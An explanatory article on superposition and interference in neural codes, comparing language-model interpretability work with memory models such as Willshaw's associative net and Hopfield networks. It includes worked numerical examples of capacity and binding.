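# Superposition and interference in neural codes: brains and language models compared

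## What does it mean for a network to represent things in superposition?

Superposition lets a neural network represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property has its own pattern of activity over many neurons, and the patterns overlap, so reading one also picks up a little of the others. The idea applies to brains as well as artificial networks, and researchers in neuroscience and AI discussed overlapping codes for decades before the word took on this meaning. The current use comes largely from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic. The group wanted to explain why single neurons in artificial networks so often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks hard to interpret.

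### Activity as a vector, features as directions

An activation vector lists how active each neuron in a group is at one moment. The group might be one layer of a language model or a patch of cortex recorded with electrodes. With two neurons, the vector is a point on a plane. With thousands, it is a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. A layer of *m* neurons has *m* dimensions, although its activity may occupy fewer.

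A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "is in French" or "contains a vertical edge". In the standard picture every feature has a direction, which is the pattern over neurons that the feature adds to the activation vector when it is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, write this as

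$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ (zero when the feature is absent) and $w_i$ is its direction.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that trained networks work this way, at least approximately. It doesn't fit every result. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the activations in one layer of an image classifier without changing their direction, and the network's label for a picture of a cougar changed to "cheetah". That should not have happened if direction alone carried the meaning. The hypothesis is still good enough to define the terms.

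A readout is any procedure that recovers a feature's value from the activation vector. The simplest is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, and the obvious weights to try are the entries of the feature's own direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and "is in French" adds 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second, while "mentions a dog" adds 0.6 to the first and subtracts 0.8 from the second. A French text about a dog then produces the activities 1.4 and −0.2. Reading for French gives 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 1, which is correct. The dog feature doesn't affect the result because the two directions are at right angles, meaning that their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

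Now add a third feature, "is a recipe", which adds 1 to the first neuron and nothing to the second. Its inner product with the French direction is 0.8, and this number is the overlap of the two. A French recipe produces the activities 1.8 and 0.6, and the readout for French returns 1.8 where it should return 1. An English recipe reads as 0.8 French. The surplus is interference. For directions of length one, the general rule is

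$$\text{reading of feature } i = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\text{overlap of } i \text{ and } j) \times f_j$$

Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the third feature had to overlap with at least one of the others. In general, some features must overlap whenever there are more features than dimensions. The rule also shows that overlap does no harm by itself, because a term in the sum matters only when the other feature is active. If only a few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity, most terms are zero most of the time.

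### One set of objects, several codes

Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) uses an example that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. The example has four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen coloured shapes, and neurons that are either on or off.

A local code for sixteen coloured shapes uses sixteen neurons, one for each. This seemingly wasteful number of neurons lets the code represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusion. A later neuron can also use a weighted sum to pick out any subset of the coloured shapes, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

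Eight neurons are enough to represent every combination of four colours and four shapes if four neurons stand for the colours and four for the shapes. A green square then turns on the "green" and "square" neurons. This is already a distributed code in the sense of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986), because each item is a pattern over several units and each unit takes part in many items. Olah calls this strategy composition. The features themselves do not overlap, since each has its own neuron.

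Four neurons are also enough to represent all sixteen coloured shapes if each gets its own four-digit binary number. Olah calls this maximal superposition. No single neuron has a particular meaning, and the code works for only one object at a time. If a green square is 0101 and a red circle is 1010, the two together turn on all four neurons, but 1111 already represents another object. A weighted sum of the neurons also can no longer pick out most colours or shapes.

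People describe both of the smaller codes as "distributed", but Olah objects that they save neurons in opposite ways. Four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns. These can represent four features that combine freely, because four such features have sixteen combinations, or sixteen items that never occur together. In general, *m* neurons can represent *m* freely combining features or 2^*m* mutually exclusive ones. Sparsity allows codes between these extremes. If features combine, but rarely more than a few at a time, then most of the possible combinations hardly ever occur, and their patterns can be used for other features. Thorpe described an intermediate code of this kind, in which neurons A and B together mean green and D and E together mean square. The colours overlap with one another, as do the shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape.

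### The definition, and neurons that only look shared

"More features than neurons" is a slogan, and it leaves out whether anyone can get the features back. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

1. Every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
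2. A single readout procedure recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance.

The measure of recovery is the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the readout}}{\text{variance of the feature}}$$

so that 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no improvement on guessing the feature's average every time. A tolerance of 0.1 asks for an $R^2$ of at least 0.9.

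The second condition excludes sets of directions from which the features cannot be recovered. It also makes superposition depend on factors outside the layer, namely the inputs one averages over, the error one accepts and the kind of readout one allows. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a weighted sum (plus a constant) meets the tolerance, and non-linear when only a more elaborate readout does. The definition can hold even for fewer features than dimensions, if their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore separately count how many recoverable features a layer carries per dimension, and counts above one are of most interest.

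The first condition concerns directions, but most of the early evidence came from looking at neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, Black and colleagues show one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles.

A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition, as a counterexample from Shi and colleagues shows. It starts with two neurons and two features, one feature per neuron, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the directions to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, and someone recording from either neuron would call it polysemantic. But the inner product of the directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. When both features are active at strength 1, the neurons' activities are 0 and 1.41, and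 a weighted sum along either direction gives exactly 1, so the features do not interfere. Rotating the code back gives each feature its own neuron again. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation, which is fair geometrically, but an experimenter who sees one neuron at a time cannot distinguish it from superposition.

Black and colleagues report that in many circumstances, the features of an artificial network do not line up with its neuron axes. They might be expected to, because each neuron applies its own nonlinearity to its own activity. This makes the neuron axes special and may push features to line up with them.

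Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, which means that a neuron's response depends on a combination of variables, such as what an animal sees and what task it is doing. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term for cells in the prefrontal cortex. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines mixed selectivity as nonlinear when the response to the combination differs from the sum of the responses to the separate variables.

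Black and colleagues equate mixed selectivity with polysemanticity in a footnote, but the two can differ. Each neuron in the rotated code responds to two features, and its response is a plain sum, so its selectivity is mixed and linear. If the two features are unrelated, the neurons are also polysemantic. Whether or not the features are related, these neurons are not evidence of superposition.

### Two features on one axis

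The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension, which could be a single artificial neuron whose activity can go below zero. Shi and colleagues work out this case in general. As a numerical example, suppose features A and B are each present on 5% of inputs, independently of each other. When present, A adds +1 to the activity and B adds −1. The overlap between the two features is −1, the largest possible in magnitude.

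A threshold readout of this code takes the activity as the value of A when it is positive and treats A as absent otherwise. It reads B the same way after flipping the sign of the activity. Artificial networks have this operation built in as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The best linear readout here instead estimates A as 0.05 plus half the activity, and B as 0.05 minus half the activity.

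| Features present | Share of inputs | Activity | Thresholded reading of A, B | Best linear reading of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| A only | 4.75% | +1 | 1, 0 | 0.55, −0.45 |
| B only | 4.75% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45, 0.55 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The thresholded readout makes no mistake in the first three rows. All of its error falls on the one input in 400 where A and B coincide, cancel out, and look like nothing. Its mean squared error for each feature is therefore 0.0025, against a variance of 0.0475, and $R^2$ comes to about 0.95. (It is 0.947, so a tolerance of 0.1 admits this code as superposition and a tolerance of 0.05 narrowly turns it away.)

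The linear readout is wrong in every case, slightly when neither feature is present and badly when one is. About four fifths of its squared error comes from the two middle rows, where it gives half the value of the feature that is present and a negative value for the one that is absent. Its $R^2$ is exactly 0.5, and making the features rarer does not improve this, because half of the variation in the activity always comes from the wrong feature. The thresholded readout has an $R^2$ of $1 - p/(1-p)$ for features present with probability $p$, which rises to 0.99 when each is present 1% of the time. These two features are therefore in non-linear superposition, and a researcher who tested only a linear readout might conclude that the layer had half lost them.

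Sharing the axis and reading it with a threshold gives a smaller total squared error than giving the whole axis to A and treating B as always absent, as long as the features are each present less than half the time. When each is present 5% of the time, the total is 0.005 with sharing. Without sharing it is 0.05, all of it on B. No readout can correct the last row of the table, though, because the activity is the same when both features are present as when neither is.

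Three features in a plane behave similarly if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an overlap of −0.5. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the threshold removes the negative ones, so the feature is recovered exactly. When two are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. When all three are active at equal strength, the activity cancels to zero, as it did on the axis.

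Interference is a nuisance in these examples, and early work on superposition mostly treated it as one. Prieto and colleagues point out that it can also help. When features tend to occur together, as the words "December" and "Christmas" do in ordinary text, a positive overlap between them lets the presence of one support the reading of the other. Their definition of superposition allows this because it requires only that features overlap and can be recovered.

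### Older meanings of the word

Cognitive scientists and modellers of the brain used "superposition" long before 2022, with two other meanings. In physics, it means that the states of a linear system can be added together. The sum at the start of this section is a superposition in that sense, whether or not any directions overlap. Black and colleagues suggest that what interpretability researchers call interference is closer to what engineers call aliasing, where different signals produce the same measurement. The last row of the table shows an example of aliasing.

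In work on short-term memory, superposition means that a network holds two or more items active at once. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, uses the word this way and describes a danger that modellers call the superposition catastrophe. If a network represents a green apple and a yellow pear by adding their patterns, the result could equally represent a yellow apple and a green pear. He attributes the problem to patterns that are not orthogonal and holds that standard deep networks inherently suffer from it. But overlap between patterns cannot be the whole explanation. Even if "green", "yellow", "apple" and "pear" each had a separate neuron, the same four neurons would be active for both pairs of fruit, because the sum does not record which colour belongs to which fruit. Interference between features and the loss of their grouping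 are separate problems, and a network can have either without the other.

*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) proposes the superposition catastrophe as a reason why some cortical neurons are so selective, because selective codes can be active together without blending. The evidence was a network that developed selective units when trained to hold several words at once. Garagnani reports that Martin later trained a comparable network to handle superposed inputs, and that it did so without such units. This weakens the inference that holding several items at once requires a selective code.

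The other older meaning, superposed storage, concerns connections rather than the activity discussed in the rest of this section. Hinton and colleagues describe a memory in which an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere as such. The network can recreate the pattern because learning has adjusted the strengths of its connections, each of which helps store many patterns. *Distributed Representation* (1989), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, defines superposition as representing many contents over the same space and treats it as the essence of all distributed representation. The thesis considers both synaptic strengths and neural activity.

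Overlap between patterns has both benefits and drawbacks in storage, as it does in activity. Hinton and colleagues note that patterns at right angles would prevent interference between stored items, but they don't think this is worth the loss of generalisation. Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the change in the connections also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions. This effect is an error when the task is to memorise unrelated facts, but otherwise it is generalisation, which requires no extra mechanism.

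## How did early memory models store many patterns in the same connections?

In the 1960s, researchers began to calculate how much a memory with superposed storage can hold, starting from an analogy with holograms. A hologram is a photographic plate that records the interference pattern between two beams of light. Shining one of the beams through the developed plate recreates the other. If the beams come from two objects, light from one object brings back an image of the other, and a single plate can hold several such pairs. Every part of the plate records something about each whole image, so damage to a corner blurs all the images a little but erases none.

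Distributed memory appealed to brain researchers because of the psychologist Karl Lashley's work on rats that had learned mazes. When he removed parts of their cortex, the harm depended on how much he removed, not where. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, credits P. J. van Heerden with first drawing the analogy between holograms and distributed memory, in 1963.

Holographic recall is noisy. Christopher Longuet-Higgins designed a "holophone", which stores sequences in time much as a hologram stores images and completes a sequence from a fragment. The signal-to-noise ratio in the completed part is roughly the length of the fragment divided by the combined length of all stored sequences. In one simulation, the device held a single sequence of 801 numbers. A fragment of 400 numbers recalled the rest with a ratio of 0.51, so the noise was about twice as strong as the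 signal. With ten sequences of 151 numbers stored, even a fragment of 106 numbers gave a ratio of only about 0.05.

### The associative net

*Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) showed how to store many patterns in the same connections without the optics of a hologram. Its associative net is a grid of input and output lines with a switch at every crossing, initially off. Storing a pair of patterns means activating some input lines and some output lines together, which permanently turns on every switch where two active lines cross. Activating the same input lines alone then recalls the output pattern. An output line fires if the number of active input lines that reach it through switches that are on equals the total number of active input lines. In a brain, the input lines could be axons, the output lines dendrites, and the switches synapses that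 start to work when the neurons on both sides fire together.

The paper's own example has eight input lines, eight output lines and four stored pairs:

| Active input lines | Output lines stored with them | Output lines that fire on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

Three pairs are recalled perfectly, but the top row has one extra output line. Output line 3 fires there because input lines 1 and 3 reach it through switches turned on by the bottom pair, and input line 2 reaches it through a switch turned on by the pair above that. This is the simplest form of interference, in which parts of two correct memories combine into a false one. It gets worse as more switches turn on, and here 32 of the 64 are on.

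The capacity follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the net has $N$ input and $N$ output lines, every pattern has $M$ active lines chosen at random, and the net has stored $R$ pairs. The fraction of switches that are on is then about

$$p = 1 - e^{-RM^2/N^2}$$

An output line that should stay silent fires only if all $M$ switches connecting it to the active input lines are on. The chance of that is about $p^M$, so recall produces roughly $Np^M$ surplus lines. If we accept one surplus line on average, the net stores the most information when half the switches are on, which requires $M = \log_2 N$. A very large net then holds 0.69 bits per switch, compared with one bit per switch in a conventional computer memory, which needs extra machinery to retrieve anything from a related pattern.

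The net can store more pairs when patterns have few active lines, because a pair with $M$ active lines per pattern uses $M^2$ switches. A net with 1,000 input and 1,000 output lines has a million switches. With ten active lines per pattern, each pair uses only 100 of them, and the net holds about 6,900 pairs. With 500 active lines, each pair uses 250,000 switches, and surplus lines begin to appear after about nine pairs. A dense pattern contains more information than a sparse one (about 995 bits against 78), but the net holds so many more sparse pairs that it stores about 540,000 bits in total with sparse patterns and 9,000 with dense ones.

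Too few active lines also cause errors, because an output line that should stay silent then needs fewer coincidences to fire. Extra active lines also protect against damage. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated that an intact net with a million input and a million output lines could hold 1.7 billion pairs with 20 active lines per pattern. To survive the loss of a quarter of its switches, the net would need 43 active lines per pattern and could hold only 160 million pairs. The same figures apply to an intact net whose cues lack a quarter of their active lines.

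Van Heerden objected in 1970 that the net could not recognise an image that had moved or changed size. Willshaw and his co-authors conceded that neither their model nor his explained how people do this. They had a better answer on noise, because a threshold removes weak unwanted signals from the output, which no purely linear device can do.

### Hopfield's network, step by step

The associative net runs once from input to output. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network in which every neuron connects to every other, and the network feeds its output back in as input until the activity stops changing. Hopfield's neurons take the values 0 and 1. The description below uses −1 and +1 instead, because the arithmetic is simpler and, as he notes, the network then holds twice as many patterns.

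Call the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$ $\xi_i^\mu$. To store $P$ patterns in $N$ neurons, the learning rule sets the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu$$

and leaves out connections from a neuron to itself. The table of all products $\xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu$ for one pattern is the pattern's outer product with itself, so the rule adds up one outer product per memory. For example, if two of 1,000 neurons agree in 30 stored patterns and disagree in 20, the connection between them has strength (30 − 20)/1,000 = 0.01. Nothing about that number reveals which 30 patterns they agreed in.

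Recall starts from an incomplete or damaged pattern. Neurons update one at a time in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs and takes the value +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if negative. Because the connections are symmetric, no update can raise the network's energy, $E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}s_i s_j$, where $s_i$ is the current value of neuron $i$. The energy cannot fall forever, so the network eventually settles. The stored patterns are useful as memories if they are among the states where the network settles.

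To check whether they are, put the network exactly in pattern 1 and compute the input to neuron $i$:

$$h_i \approx \xi_i^1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu \neq 1}\sum_{j \neq i} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu \xi_j^1$$

The first term is the signal, which pushes the neuron towards its correct value with strength 1. The rest is cross-talk from the other patterns. For random patterns it is a sum of nearly $PN$ terms, each equally likely to be $+1/N$ or $-1/N$, so its mean is zero and its variance is about $PN \times 1/N^2 = P/N$. The neuron takes the wrong value when the cross-talk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. If the cross-talk has a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of this is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $\sqrt{N/P}$. For 1,000 neurons the results are:

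| Stored patterns | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Chance that a neuron is wrong | Wrong neurons out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 4 in a million | 0.004 |
| 138 | 0.37 | 0.36% | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 13 |

The last row, where 987 of 1,000 neurons are still right, counts only the errors on the first update. Every wrong neuron then sends a wrong value to all the others, and whether the errors die out or multiply depends on how much cross-talk there already is. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to show that recall in very large networks breaks down at about $0.14N$ patterns, usually given as $0.138N$. Just below this limit, the network settles with about 1.5% of its neurons wrong, or 15 in 1,000, while just above it the network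 drifts away from the stored pattern altogether. For 1,000 neurons the limit is about 138 patterns, so a network storing 200 loses the memory even though its first update gets only about 13 neurons wrong.

Hopfield had found a similar limit, about $0.15N$, in simulations with 30 and 100 neurons. Recall broke down less sharply in networks this small. With 15 patterns in 100 neurons, about half the patterns settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest settled into quite different states. Some stable states are not memories, even far from overload. When he stored five patterns in 30 neurons and started from random activity, about 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or the same pattern with every value reversed. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

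Storing more memories than the network can hold makes all of them irretrievable. Hopfield prevented this by capping the connection strengths. If each strength must stay between −3 and +3 units, new patterns gradually overwrite old ones and the network keeps only recent memories.

This limit comes more from the learning rule than from the network. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner later showed that with the best possible connection strengths, the network can store up to $2N$ random patterns, about 14 times as many. However, the outer-product rule is more plausible for a brain because it sets the strength of each connection using only the activity of the two neurons it connects.

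Black and colleagues trace the idea of interference between overlapping features back to this work on associative memories. The cross-talk term resembles the interference formula for features, because each other pattern contributes in proportion to its overlap with the one being recalled. An important difference is that every stored pattern contributes to every recall, because the connections are always there, while a feature affects the reading of another only when it is present. Recalling one memory at a time therefore doesn't reduce this interference in a Hopfield network, and the capacity for features in an activation vector has to be calculated separately.

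In a 1991 essay, the philosopher Tim van Gelder called two contents fully superposed when a network uses the same resources to represent both, and partially superposed when only some of the resources are the same. Hopfield's network fully superposes its patterns, since every pattern changes every connection. Superposition is only partial in Willshaw's small example, where each pair uses nine of the 64 switches and some pairs share none. Van Gelder's definition concerns where a network stores its contents. It sets no limit on retrieval errors and does not require more than one content to be active at once.

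### Two patterns active at once

A Hopfield network may store 138 memories, but its activity can represent only one of them properly at a time. Hopfield considered an input made of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another. A linear memory returns the same meaningless mixture of the two associated outputs, while his network would, with high probability, settle on the output for the stronger stimulus. This is useful for recalling a memory from a damaged cue, but it is a problem for a visual system that needs to represent two objects at once.

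Keeping both patterns active causes what the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named the superposition catastrophe. As with the green apple and the yellow pear, the patterns for a red square and a blue circle have the same sum as those for a blue square and a red circle.

The binding problem is the question of how a brain knows which features go together. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012) traces the classic example of this problem to Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron.

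### Binding by timing

Von der Malsburg was one of three people who independently proposed that neurons signal grouping by when they fire. For a scene with a red square and a blue circle, the neurons for "red" and "square" would fire together, and those for "blue" and "circle" would fire together at a different moment. Their summed activity over a longer period would be the same for a red circle and a blue square, but a neuron that responds only to nearly simultaneous inputs could tell the two scenes apart.

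Some physiological evidence supports this. Velik cites recordings in which neurons oscillated in step when their receptive fields overlapped but not otherwise. Estimates of how closely the spikes must coincide range from 1 to 10 milliseconds. At 40 cycles per second, a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, which leaves room for two groups if each needs 10 milliseconds and five if each needs 5. Timing could therefore keep a few objects apart, but probably not dozens.

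Critics pointed out that much of the early evidence came from anaesthetised animals, and that synchrony seemed to start too late and too irregularly after a stimulus to explain ordinary recognition. Later recordings partly answered the objection about irregular starts. Geoffrey Ghose and John Maunsell raised the harder objection that the hypothesis explains how neurons might signal a binding but not how they compute it. Something has to determine that the red belongs to the square before the right neurons can synchronise. Synchrony could therefore be a result of binding, and recordings of synchrony alone cannot rule this out.

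Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's theory of attention also uses time, but more coarsely. Attention selects one object after another, so the features of two objects never have to be combined at once. This avoids the ambiguous sum during perception, but the theory doesn't explain how someone remembers both objects after attention has moved on.

### Binding by multiplication

Another option is to combine each colour with its shape by an operation other than addition. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from around 1990, use the outer product to produce a pattern of activity. Hopfield had used the same operation to set connection strengths.

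Take one pair of neurons for colour and another for shape. Let red be (1, 1) and blue (1, −1), and let square be (1, 1) and circle (1, −1) on the shape neurons. The outer product multiplies each colour entry by each shape entry, which takes four neurons:

$$\text{red} \otimes \text{square} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

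$$\text{blue} \otimes \text{square} + \text{red} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two scenes now have different patterns. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square" gives the square's colour. The result is (2, 2) for the first scene, which is twice the vector for red, and (2, −2) for the second, which is twice the vector for blue. The answer is exact because the vectors for "square" and "circle" are at right angles.

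Binding two patterns of 1,000 neurons with an outer product takes a million neurons, and binding the result to a third pattern takes a billion. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations compress the outer product back to the original length by adding up groups of its entries, an operation called circular convolution. The correlograph, a memory that Willshaw and colleagues had described along with their associative net, compresses in almost the same way. It has only $N$ storage points for $N^2$ pairs of lines, so all the pairs with the same difference between their positions share a point. Plate applied this kind of compression to the patterns a network manipulates while computing, as well as to its permanent store.

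Pentti Kanerva's codes also keep the length fixed, with vectors of perhaps 10,000 random entries. If the entries are +1 and −1, binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying the sum of red × square and blue × circle by "square" again gives

$$\text{red} + (\text{blue} \times \text{circle} \times \text{square})$$

because any vector of this kind multiplied by itself is all ones. The part in brackets resembles no known colour. With 10,000 entries, the average product of the whole result with "red" is 1, give or take about 0.01, and with "blue" it is 0, give or take about 0.014. The noise variance is roughly the number of bound pairs divided by the number of entries, which is Hopfield's $P/N$ again with pairs in place of stored patterns. A network would still have to compare the noisy result with the colours it knows, and an associative memory like Hopfield's could do that.

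The mathematics shows that a vector can hold bindings, but not that neurons perform these multiplications. Ghose and Maunsell's objection to synchrony also applies here, because a network must already have matched red with square before it can multiply the right pair.

### Units for combinations

The most direct solution is a local code, with one neuron for "red square" and another for "blue circle". Neuroscientists call this combination coding, and there is some evidence for it in the visual cortex, where neurons at later stages respond to increasingly complex combinations of features. The usual objection is that there are too many combinations. As Velik recounts, critics doubted that learning or genes could specify so many precise connections, and they noted that some neurons would have to stay silent for decades until their object appeared again. Ghose and Maunsell, however, estimated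 how many neurons the visual cortex would need for all the scenes a person can distinguish, and concluded that the number of combinations is not really a problem.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues' 2014 simulations concern a related ambiguity about which items are present when a network represents several at once. Suppose a network has a neuron for each letter in each position of a word. "Pin" and "tap" together activate P and T in the first position, I and A in the second, and N and P in the third. "Pan" and "tip" together activate the same neurons, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs. Adding a neuron for each whole word removes the ambiguity, and Bowers's network developed selective units consistent with that solution.

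Martin's later network worked without such units, and the word example suggests how that is possible. Neurons for adjacent pairs of letters would also distinguish the two lists, since "pin" and "tap" contain PI, IN, TA and AP, while "pan" and "tip" contain PA, AN, TI and IP. A PI neuron responds to "pin", "pit" and "pill" alike, so it is not selective for any one word. Longer lists can contain the same letter pairs even when their words differ, and the network would then need neurons for larger combinations of letters. How selective the neurons must be depends on which items the network has to hold at the same time, and a neuron for every item is the extreme case.

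## How many features fit in a given number of dimensions, and what does overlap cost?

Features cause cross-talk only when they are active, unlike the patterns stored in a Hopfield network. Capacity therefore depends on both how many features have a direction and how many are active at once. A code needs few extra dimensions to represent a longer list of features, but it needs many more if a larger number of them are active together.

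### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if each pair may be slightly off. Coin flips are enough to show this. Give each feature a direction whose entry for every neuron is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random. The overlap of two such directions is an average of $m$ random signs, so it has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard inequality to show that its size exceeds $\mu$ with a chance of at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Since $d$ directions form about $d^2/2$ pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is at most $d^2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. This is below 1 whenever

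$$d < e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

so at least one set of that many directions must keep every overlap within $\mu$.

For overlaps up to 0.2, this formula guarantees 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000, because doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions. For overlaps up to 0.1, it guarantees 72 billion directions in 10,000 dimensions but only 12 in 1,000, where 1,000 perpendicular directions are already available. With a stricter limit on overlap, a layer must therefore be wider before the formula guarantees more directions than dimensions.

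The same conclusion follows from a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. A linear map can take any $n$ points into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n$ while changing the distances between them by at most a few per cent. The constant of proportionality depends on how much change is allowed. If the points are the origin and the tips of $d$ perpendicular unit vectors, the map barely changes the vectors' lengths or the distances between their tips, so the angles between the vectors stay close to 90 degrees.

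### The least overlap possible

Some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions, and the minimum has an exact formula. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \geq \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

Shi and colleagues give a short proof using a $d \times d$ table of overlaps, in which each direction's overlap with itself is 1. The eigenvalues of this table add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero because the directions span at most $m$ dimensions. The squared entries and the squared eigenvalues have the same sum, which is smallest, at $d^2/m$, when $m$ eigenvalues each equal $d/m$. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal leaves $d(d-m)/m$ as the minimum sum of squared overlaps between different directions.

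The sum counts each pair twice and so has $d(d-1)$ terms. Dividing by that number gives the average squared overlap, and the worst overlap cannot be smaller than the average:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions. The bound on the total applies to all the features together. When the total is at its minimum, moving two directions apart pushes others closer. Directions meet the Welch bound exactly only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, apart from sign, and the directions cover the space evenly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies such sets, which mathematicians call equiangular tight frames.

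For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 10,000 × 9,000 / 1,000 = 90,000, or 9 per feature, and the Welch bound on the largest overlap is 0.030. Random directions do almost as well on average. Each squared overlap averages 1/1,000, so the total is about 99,990, only 11% above the minimum. But the largest overlap among their roughly 50 million pairs is likely to be about 0.18, six times the Welch bound. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) point out in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* that the worst overlap of random directions is of order $\sqrt{\log m / m}$, and that reducing it to order $1/\sqrt{m}$ takes a special construction from finite field theory. Random directions are therefore a fair model for typical inputs but a poorer one for the worst inputs.

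### Reading one feature out of 10,000

A linear readout can use any weights $v_i$ for feature $i$, and the activation vector may contain noise $\xi$. Shi and colleagues split the reading into three parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i) f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j) f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{v_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{noise}}$$

Interference comes from overlap between one feature's readout weights and the other features' directions. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents only "is in French", along (0.8, 0.6), and "is a recipe", along (1, 0). The two directions have an overlap of 0.8, but the weights (0, 1.67) read French without interference because the recipe feature activates only the first neuron, which has a weight of zero. However, these weights amplify noise in the second neuron by two thirds. With more features than dimensions,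 no choice of weights can remove interference from every feature at once.

Return to the 10,000 features on random directions in 1,000 dimensions, without noise for now. Let each feature have the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Read each one along its own direction and count it as present if the reading exceeds 0.5. When ten features are active, the reading of an absent feature is a sum of ten overlaps, each with variance 1/1,000. The standard deviation of the cross-talk is therefore

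$$\sqrt{10/1{,}000} = 0.1$$

and a false alarm requires cross-talk five standard deviations above zero. If the cross-talk has a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of that is 2.9 in 10 million. With 9,990 absent features, this comes to 0.003 false alarms per input, or one in about 350 inputs.

When 100 features are active, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100/1{,}000} = 0.316$, and the threshold is only 1.58 standard deviations away. Each of the 9,900 inactive features then has a 5.7% chance of exceeding the threshold, which gives about 9,900 × 0.0569 = 563 false alarms. About 94 of the 100 active features also exceed it, so six out of seven features above the threshold are inactive.

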